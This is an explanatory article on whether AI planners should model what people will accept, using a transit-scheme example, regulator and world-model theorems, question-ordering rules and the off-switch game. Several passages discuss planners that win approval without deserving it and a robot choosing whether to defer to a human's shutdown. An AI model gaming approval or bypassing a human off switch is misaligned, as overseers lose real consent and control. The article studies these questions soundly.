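# Whether AI planners need a model of what people will accept, and how far proxy predictors can replace one

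## What it means for a planner to model acceptance

A planner is a system that searches for a course of action for people or machines to carry out. Examples include the route finder on a phone and the program a transit agency uses to decide where its buses should go. Most plans made for people take effect only if someone accepts them, as when a driver takes the suggested turn, a patient agrees to the treatment, or a council votes for the tram line. Whoever builds a planner therefore has to decide whether it should predict people's answers, ask for them, or plan without regard to them.

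Researchers in transport and operations (the study of how organisations allocate vehicles, stock and staff) build predictions of how people will respond into planners because they expect cheaper or better-used plans. Researchers in AI safety, who study how to keep capable AI systems from doing harm, have been more wary. Some argue that a system able to predict what people will approve can produce plans that win approval without deserving it, and that planners with little information about people would be safer.

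### Acceptance, endorsement and adherence

Acceptance means that the people concerned actually agree to a proposed plan, while endorsement on reflection means that they would agree to it if they were well informed and unhurried. The AI safety researchers Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant drew nearly the same distinction in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They separated actual preferences, which are what people want upon reflection, from the procedures that evaluate those preferences, such as approval, or what looks good to somebody with limited time to think.

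People can accept a plan that they later would not endorse. For example, a city might approve a rail scheme because of attractive drawings and a ridership forecast nobody checked, then find five years later that few people live near the stations. The residents did accept the scheme, but they would now withdraw their approval.

There is some field evidence of the opposite case, in which people turn down a good plan. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) cites an experiment at a car parts retailer where merchants overrode a data-driven tool 71.24% of the time. Profitability fell by 5.77% as a result, so on average the advice they rejected was better than their own judgment. But a refusal does not by itself show whether the planner or the person is mistaken. Overriding the tool raised profits on products in their growth stage, probably because the tool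 had little sales history to use and the merchants knew more. Warehouse workers at the Chinese retailer Alibaba also packed some orders into smaller boxes than the software recommended, because the software did not account for items that fold or compress.

Adherence is how far people carry out a plan after accepting it. The best-known case of people accepting a plan and then not following it comes from medicine. In its report on long-term therapies, the World Health Organization (WHO, 2003) defined adherence as the extent to which a person's behaviour "corresponds with agreed recommendations from a health care provider", and distinguished it from compliance, which does not require the patient's agreement. Adherence among patients with chronic diseases in developed countries averages about 50%. This figure is only a rough guide, because most of the studies WHO reviewed did not make clear whether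 patients had agreed to the treatment. Some of the measured non-adherence may therefore come from patients who never accepted it.

Operations researchers use "adherence" more loosely. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet count the merchants' overrides as partial adherence, although the merchants had agreed to nothing. Under the definitions above, such an override is a rejection. The distinction matters in practice because a rejected plan usually leaves things as they were, whereas a partly followed plan can make them worse. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also prove that even rare departures from a recommended course can produce results arbitrarily worse than either following it fully or keeping the old practice.

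### Three plans for a city

Suppose a planner proposes transit schemes to a city, which can accept or reject them. The planner has three candidate schemes and scores each by its own measure of worth, which might combine travel times, running costs and passenger numbers. If the city rejects a scheme, nothing changes, and the planner counts that outcome as 0.

| Plan | Worth if accepted | Chance of acceptance | Worth multiplied by chance |
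|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.1 | 10 |
| B | 70 | 0.6 | 42 |
| C | 40 | 0.9 | 36 |

Plan A scores so well because its line takes the shortest path, but building it would demolish a neighbourhood. The planner's measure doesn't count the value residents place on that neighbourhood.

In the city, the 0.1 chance of acceptance reflects a real loss that A's score of 100 omits, so it is mostly wrong to treat A as the best plan and the public as an obstacle to it. For the car-parts merchants, that view would often have been right. A prediction of acceptance can therefore help show both whether a plan will go ahead and whether the planner has valued it correctly. The planner cannot separate the two from the number alone, because the table would look exactly the same if the residents had opposed A over a false rumour about noise.

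### Where the prediction sits

A human model is any representation inside a system that predicts what people believe, want, judge or do. The chances in the table could belong to either of two kinds of human model.

An explicit acceptance model is a separate, inspectable component that predicts whether people will accept a given plan. Engineers can give it a plan, get a score such as 0.1, compare that prediction with a real vote, and replace the component if its predictions are poor.

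An implicit acceptance model holds the same information in a system's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or in its policy (its rule for choosing what to do), with no separate component. Suppose engineers trained the city's planner on thousands of past schemes and the result of each vote. It might never draw a line through an old neighbourhood. Its proposals would look much like those of a planner that had the 0.1 figure, even though no part of it would output that number.

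Implicit models are harder to rule out. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that even abstract tasks such as puzzles carry some information about the people who set them, and that a mass transit system, being for human use, is difficult to specify at all without modelling its users. In *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*, a debate transcribed by Bensinger (2021), Rohin Shah of the AI company DeepMind preferred to rate human modelling on a scale from 0 to 10 rather than as a yes or no. He held that a system's place on the scale depends mainly on its task, and less on the source of the feedback that trains it. If he is right, a transit planner will model people to some degree whatever its builders intend.

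A proxy predictor is a cheaper or indirect substitute for people's own judgement of a plan. This role makes it a proxy, wherever its information is held. *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making* (2025) gives an example from the same field as the three plans. A simulated transit agency chooses among 27 policies, each combining a flat fare, a sales tax and a fee on drivers. Agents run by a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, represent the city's communities and vote on the policies, and the study compares their choices with those of a conventional model of travel demand. The votes are evidence about real residents only to the extent that the agents imitate them well.

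A proxy predictor doesn't need to contain a human model. A count of the homes that a plan would demolish doesn't measure anyone's opinions, but it would still flag plan A in the example. An explicit acceptance model is also a proxy predictor whenever somebody uses its output instead of asking people.

### Four designs

**Propose and wait.** The planner ranks plans by its own measure, shows the result and lets people decide whether to accept it. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) describes Google Maps as working this way. It scores possible routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, displays the best one, and lets the user take it or change the settings. This design requires no estimate of acceptance. In the city example, the planner proposes plan A first. If the city will hear only one proposal, the result is worth 10 on average. If the planner can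 propose B after a refusal, and then C, the average rises to about 61, more than any single proposal offers. This calculation assumes that asking has no downside and that rejecting one plan doesn't change the city's view of the next, which might not hold for a real council.

**A separate predictor can filter finished plans.** The planner searches without regard to acceptance, and the predictor then removes plans that people would probably refuse. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, recommends using models of human disapproval in roughly this way, to drop options with predictable and excessively bad side effects. When people would probably be concerned about an option but their approval is uncertain, he would have the system ask them for advice. In the example, the result depends on the minimum chance of acceptance that the engineers set. A minimum of 0.5 removes A and leaves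 B as the best remaining plan. At 0.8 only C remains, and at 0.05 all three pass, so A wins. Drexler also notes that predicting whether people would approve of an event is a different task from predicting the event, so a filter can catch a demolition that the plan describes but will miss a flood that the planner failed to foresee.

**The planner can include predicted acceptance in its objective.** It then scores a plan by the results expected from proposing it, so winning acceptance raises the score. With this acceptance-seeking objective, the planner multiplies each plan's worth by its chance of acceptance and picks B, which scores 42.

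Transport researchers have built planners on this pattern. Guan, Basciftci and Van Hentenryck (2022), in *Bilevel Optimization and Heuristic Algorithms for Integrating Latent Demand into the Design*, treat network design as two nested optimisation problems. In the outer problem, the agency chooses which links to open, and the inner problem finds each rider's route through the resulting network. The model assumes that existing passengers always travel. A choice function covers people who now use other transport, such as their own cars. It takes the trip on offer and returns yes or no, and these answers affect the agency's costs and revenue, and therefore which network is best. The function is an explicit acceptance model in the full sense, because the agency can replace it without rebuilding the rest of the planner.

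An earlier paper on the same kind of problem, *Bilevel Optimization for On-Demand Multimodal Transit Systems* (2019), reports that ignoring these potential riders can raise an agency's costs by about 7.5%. The riders' decisions came from a preference model, so the estimate depends on that model's accuracy. Acceptance in these systems is also narrower than a city's vote, because each traveller decides about one trip and nobody asks the residents whether they want the network.

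A planner can **plan as if acceptance were given**, scoring each plan by the results expected if people accept it. This acceptance-conditional objective ignores the chance of acceptance and picks A, which scores 100. Much existing software does this by default. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet say that most algorithmic recommendations come from an optimisation that assumes perfect implementation, and Guan and colleagues say that many transit design methods take passenger demand as known and fixed. Drexler recommends the same objective for systems that give advice, because it removes the gain from manipulating the client.

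The designs can overlap. A route finder searches for a route as if the driver will follow it, and after the search it checks whether the driver does.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet propose something between the last two designs. Their planner includes a number θ, between 0 and 1, for how readily a person follows its recommendations. The behaviour it plans for is a mixture:

π_eff = θ·π_alg + (1 − θ)·π_base

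Here π_alg is the recommended policy, π_base is what the person did before, and π_eff is what actually happens. The planner looks for the recommendation that makes the mixture perform best. In the basic version θ is fixed, so the planner cannot raise its score by making a recommendation more agreeable. This version would also not help the city, because using one θ for all three plans shrinks their scores in the same proportion and leaves A ranked first. The adjustment helps over a series of decisions, where a good first step may depend on a second step that the person might not take.

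### The two disputed questions

One disagreement is over whether the planner needs to hold probabilities like those in the table. It can replace some of them by asking people, as the propose-and-wait design shows, and might replace others with a measure that never mentions people. But a planner that does well at a task that involves many people may still end up with the information implicitly, even if nobody built it in.

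There is also disagreement over whether it is safe for a planner to model what people will accept. Kumar and Garrabrant worry chiefly about losing an independent audit, which means checking a plan against a judgement the planner was not fitted to. If the planner already models people's judgement, their approval is weaker evidence that the plan is good. How much weaker depends on selection pressure, meaning how hard a search picks among candidates by a score. A small error in the predicted chances of acceptance may not affect a choice among three plans, but the winner among a million may well be a plan whose chances the predictor has overestimated.

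The dispute began in 2012, when Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell proposed "tool AI", software that displays its best plan and leaves people to act on it. The Singularity Institute, the AI-risk charity he was criticising, published replies. Two texts continued the dispute in 2019, Drexler's on advice and Kumar and Garrabrant's on human models. When Garrabrant and Shah debated in February 2021, they agreed that some tasks require more modelling of people than others but disagreed about where research effort should go. Shah summarised both positions in a comment on Bensinger's transcript. Garrabrant wanted some effort put into avoiding human models, which he thought was much more neglected than improving human oversight. Shah thought success with very little human modelling was much less likely and wanted a lot more work on oversight.

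## Whether planning for people forces a model of them

Engineers can leave an acceptance model out of a planner and still end up with one that behaves as though it knew what people will accept. The argument that this must happen in any competent planner has three premises:

1. The planner's success depends on how people respond to its plans.
2. A competent planner must therefore act differently when people's responses differ.
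3. Anything that acts differently as people's responses differ carries information about those responses.

In the transit example, a planner that scores plans by multiplying worth by chance of acceptance proposes plan B, whose chance is 0.6. If B's chance were 0.3, its score would drop to 21 and the planner would propose C instead. Somebody who knows the other figures and that the planner is competent can infer from its choice of B that B's chance is not 0.3.

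This is very little information, and few people would call it a model of the city. Several theorems address how much a planner must know to do well, and in what sense that knowledge is a model.

### The good regulator theorem

The oldest of these results comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) analysed regulators, which respond to disturbances to keep an outcome steady. In their airport example, the regulator is the control tower, and the rest of the system includes the positions of the aircraft and the fuel left in their tanks. The state of the system and the tower's action together produce an outcome. Conant and Ashby measured success by the entropy of the outcomes, which is 0 when the outcome is always the same and grows as outcomes vary more.

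To prove this, suppose a regulator achieves the lowest possible outcome entropy but sometimes responds to the same state with two actions that produce different outcomes. It could lower the entropy further by shifting some probability from the rarer outcome to the more common one, which is a contradiction. So all the actions it takes in any one state must lead to the same outcome, and it can drop all but one without changing the result. The simplest optimal regulator therefore takes one fixed action in each state, which makes its actions a function of the system's state.

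Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system. They concede that regulators that are not models in this sense can do equally well, but say these are unnecessarily complex. They also allow that designers might build the model explicitly, or that it might have "simply developed as the regulator was improved".

This sense of "model" is very weak. A planner that always proposes a scheme so bad that every city refuses it would count as an optimal regulator, because the outcome never varies and so has an entropy of 0. Its action is also a function of public opinion, since a constant is a function. By Conant and Ashby's definition, this planner models the public, although it would do the same thing whatever the public thought. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, also object that the supposed model could be a constant.

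The proof also assumes that the regulator sees the state of the system directly, so a transit planner would have to see directly what residents think. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) says the theorem has little relevance to neural networks, because its premises are highly unlikely to hold in real settings. The theorem is still popular, and *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) reports over 1,700 citations for the original paper.

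### Wentworth's repair

*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, first considers a regulator that sees only some evidence about the state and maximises expected utility, the average value of its results. When two pieces of evidence support the same beliefs about the state, the regulator faces the same decision problem, so the simplest optimal regulator treats them alike. Its action then depends on the evidence only through the posterior, the probabilities a perfect reasoner would assign after seeing that evidence. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) extends this version to partly random outcomes.

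This still shows only that the regulator behaves as if it worked out the probabilities. A table listing an action for every possible piece of evidence would produce the same behavior without containing any estimates.

To rule out the table, Wentworth added a memory. The regulator receives evidence, keeps a summary of it, and only later learns which decision it faces. He proves that the summary must match the posterior one to one under four conditions:

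- The regulator decides optimally.
- Its information arrives in at least two parts, and it has to carry the first part forward.
- Storage is costly, so it keeps as little as it can without deciding worse.
- The later decisions are varied enough that any two different posteriors would call for different actions in at least one of them.

The argument depends mostly on the last condition. Suppose the planner surveys residents in spring, and in autumn the council names a rival to plan B. If the rival is always plan C, which scores 36, the planner only has to store a single yes or no for whether B's chance exceeds 0.51, since 0.51 × 70 is about 36. If the council might name a rival with any score, the planner has to store the chance itself. A rival scoring 41, for example, would beat B if B's chance were 0.58 but lose to it if the chance were 0.60.

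Wentworth's result gives a much better reason to speak of a model than the 1970 theorem does, but it describes an ideal planner. A real one makes mistakes and may have room to store far more than the minimum, so its memory could hold an approximate estimate mixed with a lot of other material.

### The world-model theorem

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced optimality with a measurable standard of competence. They describe an environment as a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each next state. A world model approximates those probabilities. The environment can include people. If the state is "plan B is before the council" and the action is "propose it", the probability of reaching the state "accepted" is B's chance of acceptance, so a world model that covers this step is also a human model.

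The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities stay constant. It also assumes that the agent sees the full state, has at least two actions, and never acts at random. The agent acts on a goal it receives, which is either a series of sub-goals to reach in order or a choice between such series. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest series.

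Competence means satisfying a regret bound, which limits how far the agent falls short of the best possible agent:

P(the agent reaches the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) · P(the best possible agent reaches it)

A δ of 0.2 means that the agent succeeds at least 80% as often as the best agent could. If the bound holds for every goal up to depth n, anybody who can set the agent goals and watch its choices can compute an estimate p̂ of each probability p, with an error of at most

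|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The error shrinks as δ falls or n grows. Even an agent that fails often must hold accurate probabilities if its success rate on very long goals stays within a fixed fraction of the best possible.

### Reading an acceptance estimate from a planner's bets

The proof works by offering the agent a series of either-or goals and finding where it changes its choice. To apply this to acceptance, again with invented numbers, suppose the planner will propose plan B ten times, with a 0.6 chance of acceptance each time, whatever happened before. An auditor asks it to aim for either "at most k acceptances" or "more than k", and its first action commits it to one of them.

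| k | Chance of at most k | Chance of more than k | Better bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.83 | more than 4 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.63 | more than 5 |
| 6 | 0.62 | 0.38 | at most 6 |
| 7 | 0.83 | 0.17 | at most 7 |

A competent planner switches at k = 6, which gives an estimate of 6/10, or 0.6. The estimate is coarse, because any chance between about 0.55 and 0.65 would produce the same switch. With a hundred proposals, the switch would come at 60, which narrows the range to roughly 0.595 to 0.605. Planner mistakes widen the range again. With ten proposals, a planner with a δ of 0.5 could switch at 5, 6 or 7 and still satisfy the bound.

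We can also learn almost nothing about unlikely reactions from ten proposals. If each proposal had a 5% chance of setting off a lawsuit, the most likely result would be no lawsuits, and the planner would bet on "at most 0", as it would if the chance were 1%. Richens and colleagues note that an agent with limited foresight doesn't need to learn about such rare events. For a transit planner, these could include some of the most damaging public responses.

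The switch shows the chance the planner acts on, which may be wrong. A planner that believed B's chance was 0.8 would switch at 8. At k = 7 it would bet on "more than 7", which wins 17% of the time, when the other bet would win 83%. The theorem excludes such a planner by requiring competence, which ties the recovered number to the real chance. Richens and colleagues add that if an agent merely acts consistently with its own beliefs, the same procedure recovers those beliefs.

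They tested a simplified version of the procedure on randomly generated environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, so none satisfied the regret bound. The procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as agents learned to handle longer goals. These environments contained no people. A city council would fit the assumptions much less well, because its members remember the last vote and it can't return to the starting point once builders have demolished a neighbourhood. A route finder that suggests the same detour to one driver after another fits the assumptions better than a council does.

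### Random choices and hidden opinions

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) relaxes several of these assumptions. It proves that agents that choose at random must also contain a world model if δ is below 0.5. Above that limit, an agent could satisfy the bound by flipping a coin on every bet, and its choices would reveal nothing.

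Cifuentes also found simpler bets that work, at least for agents that don't randomise. In the acceptance example, an auditor could first ask the planner to choose between one acceptance and one refusal. The planner chooses the acceptance, so B's chance of accepting is above 0.5. The auditor then offers a choice between two acceptances in a row (probability 0.36) and a single refusal (probability 0.4). The planner chooses the refusal, which puts B's chance below about 0.62. These bets require the planner to be good at far fewer kinds of goal, so the theorem is harder to dismiss as a result about unrealistically general agents.

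His treatment of hidden states matters more for planners that deal with people, since nobody can observe opinions directly. The theorem still holds when the agent sees only part of the state, as long as its goals refer to the actual state. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, it can be optimal without modeling the underlying state. A planner that pursues recorded votes, which are observable, may therefore have to maintain an estimate of how people will vote, but these theorems don't require it to represent what people would endorse on reflection, which generally can't be observed.

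Cifuentes warns that his proof assumes the agent has unlimited time, and that the result might not hold if there is a penalty for delay. Most real planners work under such a penalty.

Another extension covers an agent that isn't told which environment it is in. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) argues that such an agent must hold any world model in its memory, because it can rely only on its own past observations. A planner that moved between cities without knowing how they differed would be in this position, and would have to learn about each city from the responses to its earlier proposals.

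### Where the argument fails

The argument assumes that success depends on how people respond, which is false for some planners. A planner with an acceptance-conditional objective scores each plan as if people will accept it. It will pick plan A whether the chance of acceptance is 0.1 or 0.9, so we can't infer anything about acceptance from its choices. It may still need to predict how people travel to work out what A is worth.

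A planner can also do well without adjusting its actions to the chances of acceptance. When the council will hear every proposal and refusals carry no penalty, a propose-and-wait planner does best by offering the plans in order of worth, whatever their chances. Richens and colleagues cite a similar idea from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, that the world is its own best model. The chances start to matter when the number of proposals is limited. If the council will hear only two, proposing B and then C is worth about 56 on average, compared with 48 for A and then B.

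Planners that look only one step ahead are another exception. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal at goals it must reach immediately after its first action even if its choices put no limit on the outcome probabilities. Suppose a planner wants only an immediate yes and chooses C over B. This shows that C is at least as likely as B to win acceptance, but the chances could be 0.9 and 0.6 or 0.02 and 0.01.

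However, the exemption covers only goals that the agent either reaches or misses. A planner that weighs chances against worth reveals more about its beliefs. An auditor could offer it a scheme that needs no vote and gradually raise that scheme's worth. The planner would abandon B once the certain scheme was worth more than 42. Dividing 42 by B's worth of 70 gives 0.6, the chance the planner assigns to B passing its vote. Leonard Savage's theory of decision infers beliefs from choices in a related way. Richens and colleagues point out that beliefs inferred this way need not reflect anything the agent has learned about its real environment.

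The remaining premise, that such a planner carries information about people, is hard to deny, but people dispute whether that information amounts to a model. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove that an observer can interpret any successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as new input arrives. They stress that this interpretation comes from the observer and that the beliefs may be trivial, which is how they explain simple artificial creatures that perform tasks with no apparent model. Richens and colleagues make a stronger claim, because their procedure recovers actual probabilities, but they say their theorem doesn't show that an agent uses its world model to plan. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes the term "world model" as still ambiguous and notes that one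 can view even a policy as implicitly containing a model.

So the theorems support an implicit acceptance model but give no reason to expect a separate component. If a capable agent already holds the information, a separate component has to be justified by other benefits, such as being able to inspect it. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) takes the result further, citing Richens and colleagues as proof that general-purpose agents need world models and building an explicit one for agents that work through language. Richens and colleagues also think their result favours explicit designs.

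By the same reasoning, removing an explicit acceptance model has limited benefit. If engineers keep selecting the planner for results that depend on people agreeing over many steps, and it keeps doing well, much of the same information will be held elsewhere in the planner.

### User models in language models

Work on chatbots provides direct evidence of implicit human models. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) extracted data on the user's age, gender, educational level and socioeconomic status from the internal state of a prominent open-source language model during conversations. They call this information the system's "user model", and they built a dashboard that displays it beside the chat in real time. People who tried the dashboard appreciated seeing the internal state, and it helped them notice biased behaviour.

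Extracting a user's age from a network doesn't prove that the network uses it. Richens and colleagues note that in this kind of research, the extraction tool may supply part of the model that researchers think they have found. The dashboard partly addresses this problem, because it also lets people control the user model and thereby the chatbot's behaviour.

Still, a user model of this kind is not an acceptance model. A planner who knows that a resident is elderly and well educated doesn't thereby know how that resident will vote on a tram line. The theorems suggest that a language model would also acquire an estimate of what people will accept if its training rewarded long tasks that succeed only when people agree, but Chen and colleagues did not look for one.

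A planner's model of people could be difficult to find in current systems. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) reports that agents built on language models often have only fragments of a world model, spread across their prompts, weights, stored documents, tools and controlling code, where engineers struggle to inspect or update them. An engineer who wanted to remove such a planner's information about people would have to search all of these places.

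## When to predict an answer and when to ask

The value of an acceptance estimate depends on how easily the planner can ask instead. Suppose the city council will hear only one of the three transit schemes. A planner that uses the chances of acceptance proposes B, which brings 42 on average, while a planner that ranks the schemes by worth alone proposes A, which brings 10. Using the chances therefore adds 32 on average.

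If a planner could put every scheme to the council without using any time or money, knowing in advance what the council will accept would be of no use. In most real cases, each proposal takes staff time and perhaps a public hearing, so that knowledge has some value.

### The best order of proposals

Suppose that each proposal costs c, that the council's answers are independent of one another, and that the process ends with the first yes. Consider two plans, i and j, that sit next to each other in the planner's order. Their worths are v_i and v_j and their chances p_i and p_j. Swapping them changes nothing for the plans before them. The plans after them get a hearing only if the council refuses both i and j, which is equally likely either way. So we only need to compare what the two plans bring between them. With i first, this is

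p_i·v_i − c + (1 − p_i)·(p_j·v_j − c)

Subtracting the same expression with i and j exchanged leaves

p_i·p_j·(v_i − v_j) + c·(p_i − p_j)

Plan i should go first when this is positive. Dividing by p_i·p_j turns the condition into

v_i − c/p_i > v_j − c/p_j

A planner that keeps swapping adjacent plans when they are in the wrong order ends up ranking them by v − c/p. It should drop any plan with a negative index, because proposing that plan is a net loss on average.

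The index comes from Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979), in which Pandora faces a row of closed boxes, each with its own opening fee and its own odds of containing various rewards. A box's reservation price is the sure reward that would leave her indifferent between taking it and paying to open the box. She should open the boxes in descending order of reservation price and stop once her best find exceeds the reservation price of every closed box. If a box has an opening fee c and contains a reward R with probability p and nothing otherwise, its reservation price is R − c/p. The general proof, which *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) describes as a local improvement argument, also works by showing that a different first choice can be improved.

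The rule can favour starting with an option that will probably fail. In Weitzman's example, a firm can develop two technologies for making the same product. Alpha costs 15, takes one period, and saves 100 or 55 with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes two periods, and has a 20% chance of saving 240 but otherwise saves nothing. With interest at 10% per period, developing only alpha is worth 55.5 on average, and developing only omega is worth 19.7. The firm should still start with omega, which gives 56.3 on average, against 55.9 if it starts with alpha. If omega succeeds, the firm can skip alpha, and if omega fails, it can still develop alpha.

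Plan A is the transit scheme least likely to be accepted. Its index is 100 − 10c, where c is the cost of a proposal. The planner should propose it first if c is below 3.6, second if c is between 3.6 and 6.75, third if c is between 6.75 and 10, and not at all if c is higher. The table compares this ordering with that of a planner that lacks the acceptance probabilities and always proposes A, then B, then C.

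| Cost per proposal | Average result in order of worth | Average result in best order | Gain from knowing the chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.76 | 60.76 (A, B, C) | 0 |
| 5 | 49.46 | 50.16 (B, A, C) | 0.70 |
| 8 | 42.68 | 45.28 (B, C, A) | 2.60 |
| 20 | 15.56 | 28.40 (B, C) | 12.84 |

The chances of acceptance affect the ranking only through the term c/p, which disappears when c is 0. Under these assumptions, a planner doesn't need an acceptance model if asking has no downside.

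### What a wrong estimate costs

Suppose each proposal costs 5 and the planner estimates A's chance at 0.2, twice the true figure. A's index becomes 75, above B's index of about 62, so the planner proposes A first. This lowers the average result by 0.70, from 50.16 to 49.46. A bigger overestimate of A would not lower it further, because A is already first.

The same kind of mistake is far worse when the council will hear only one proposal. A planner that puts A's chance at 0.45 scores it at 45, picks it over B, and gets 10 on average instead of 42.

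But allowing repeated proposals doesn't always reduce the loss from an error. If the planner estimates B's chance of acceptance at 0.1 when it is really 0.6, it will propose B last, after C. The council accepts C nine times in ten, so the planner rarely gets to propose B. If each proposal subtracts 5 from the result, the mistake lowers the average to 36.23, a loss of almost 14. With a single proposal, the planner would have picked C over B and lost only 6.

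Weitzman also warns that his rule doesn't find the best order when Pandora may open only some of the boxes. In the earlier case of two free proposals, a planner following the index would propose A and then B, although B and then C does better. The planner has to choose which two plans to propose before it can use the rule to order them.

### When one answer affects the next

The ordering rule assumes that refusing one plan doesn't change the chances of the others, but council members could get tired of hearing proposals. If each refusal cut the chances of all remaining plans by a fifth, the order A, B, C would average about 51 and the order B, C, A about 54, even with no fee. The planner would then still need the acceptance model when questions are free.

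Some proposals may also reduce people's trust in the planner. Residents who have just fought off the demolition of their neighbourhood might be less open to the planner's next proposal. In the example with free proposals, if refusing A lowered the chances that people would accept B and C by more than about 9%, the planner would do better to start with B.

A refusal can also help predict the answers to other proposals. If the council rejects A because the city has no money, it will probably reject B and C too. If it objects only to the demolition, it may accept them. Weitzman thought it plausible that Pandora should favour boxes whose contents reveal a lot about the others, but he expected the best strategy to be very complicated in general. Adam (1999) found in *Learning while Searching for the Best Alternative* that ranking by reservation prices is still optimal for a large class of ways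 a searcher might learn, so a planner can handle some dependence between answers.

Planners can learn from having their plans rejected. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles or scheduling staff, for agents based on language models. An operator knows facts that are missing from the agent's records, for instance that one driver must be back by 10:00. The agent asks questions and submits a plan, which it may revise up to twice if the operator rejects it. When people played the operator on 22 of the tasks, revisions reduced the share of plans that were impossible to carry out from 32.9% to 7.6%.

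However, people often didn't explain what was wrong. After an incorrect plan, 43% of human replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of replies from an ordinary language model playing the operator. The human figure comes from only 19 participants, who worked from notes and weren't running a real depot. Still, tests with simulated people may make refusals look much more informative than they are.

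### Which questions are worth asking

A planner can also ask questions before it proposes anything. Suppose again that the council will hear only one proposal, but the planner can first commission a perfectly reliable poll on how the council would respond to one plan.

- A poll about B is worth 14.4. If the answer is yes, the planner proposes B and gets 70. If it is no, the planner switches to C, which brings 36 on average.
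- A poll about A is worth 5.8, because one time in ten it lets the planner propose A and get 100.
- A poll about C is worth nothing. Even a certain yes to C brings only 40, and B already brings 42 on average.

The value of a question therefore depends on whether its answer could change the plan. The poll about C would reduce the planner's uncertainty without improving its decision. In Drexler's proposal, uncertainty about approval prompts consultation, but that uncertainty alone does not make a question worthwhile.

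Tang and colleagues applied this idea to their benchmark and used optimisation software to work out which hidden facts matter. In a task about blending candy, the true prices of glucose syrup and maltose both lower the best achievable profit. But only the maltose price changes the best blend, so once the agent knows everything else, only the maltose price is worth asking about. The benchmark also pairs facts that change the best plan with similar-sounding facts that don't.

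Four leading language models were not very good at telling which hidden facts would change the plan. They uncovered 39–52% of the facts that changed it and 32–41% of those that didn't. When the request left out the hidden facts, 58–98% of the models' initial plans were infeasible, compared with 5–28% when they received all the facts at the start. Most of the failures therefore came from not finding out what they needed.

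*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that, before asking a question, weighs the expected gain from the answer against the mental effort it demands of the user. In tests that included medical diagnosis and flight booking, the system matched or beat the best hand-tuned rules, by up to 1.36 points of utility when questions demanded a lot of effort.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, a system that decides when to ask the user a question. It lists some things the user might mean and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. For each possible question, it simulates the user's answers and estimates how good its next action would be after each one. It asks only if the expected result, minus a penalty for asking, is better than the result of acting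 at once.

On a set of household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences. A system fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also did better than a system that always asked. When users could easily correct the assistant afterwards, asking first often brought no benefit. However, a language model played the user in these experiments, and real people may give less helpful corrections, as they did in Tang and colleagues' study.

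REVOIR can limit the number of questions it asks because it predicts the answers. A planner that does this still needs a model of people, including some idea of how they will respond to being asked.

### The off-switch game

In the ordering problem, the planner knows what each plan is worth and is uncertain only about the council's answer. It also needs the council's agreement before it can act. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, studied what changes if the searcher may take a box without opening it. Doing so saves the fee but risks a disappointing reward. With this option, the best order and the best time to stop can both differ from Weitzman's. A planner that can act without permission faces a similar choice about whether to ask first.

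*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses the choice between predicting and asking for a robot that wants to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. The robot has a possible action in mind. It can act immediately, without consulting the human; announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off; or switch itself off, which has a value of 0.

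Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. If the robot acts immediately, it gets 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. A rational human who knows the action's value will allow it when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so if the robot leaves the decision to the human, it gets 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, a gain of 4.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the other two moves, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. As with the reliable poll, free information can't make the decision worse, and it helps if it might change what happens.

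People make mistakes, of course. If the human gives the wrong answer at rate e, waiting yields

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

Waiting is better than acting as long as e is below 0.4, which is also the robot's own chance of being wrong if it acts. If the stakes are equal on both sides and the robot estimates that the action is more likely good than bad, waiting is better exactly when the human errs less often than the robot would. A robot that is 95% sure of its plan would wait only for someone who is wrong less than 5% of the time.

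Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to offer the child an off switch. They also model a human who makes fewer errors as the stakes rise. In this model too, the robot's incentive to wait for the human's decision grows with its uncertainty and shrinks as the human becomes less reliable.

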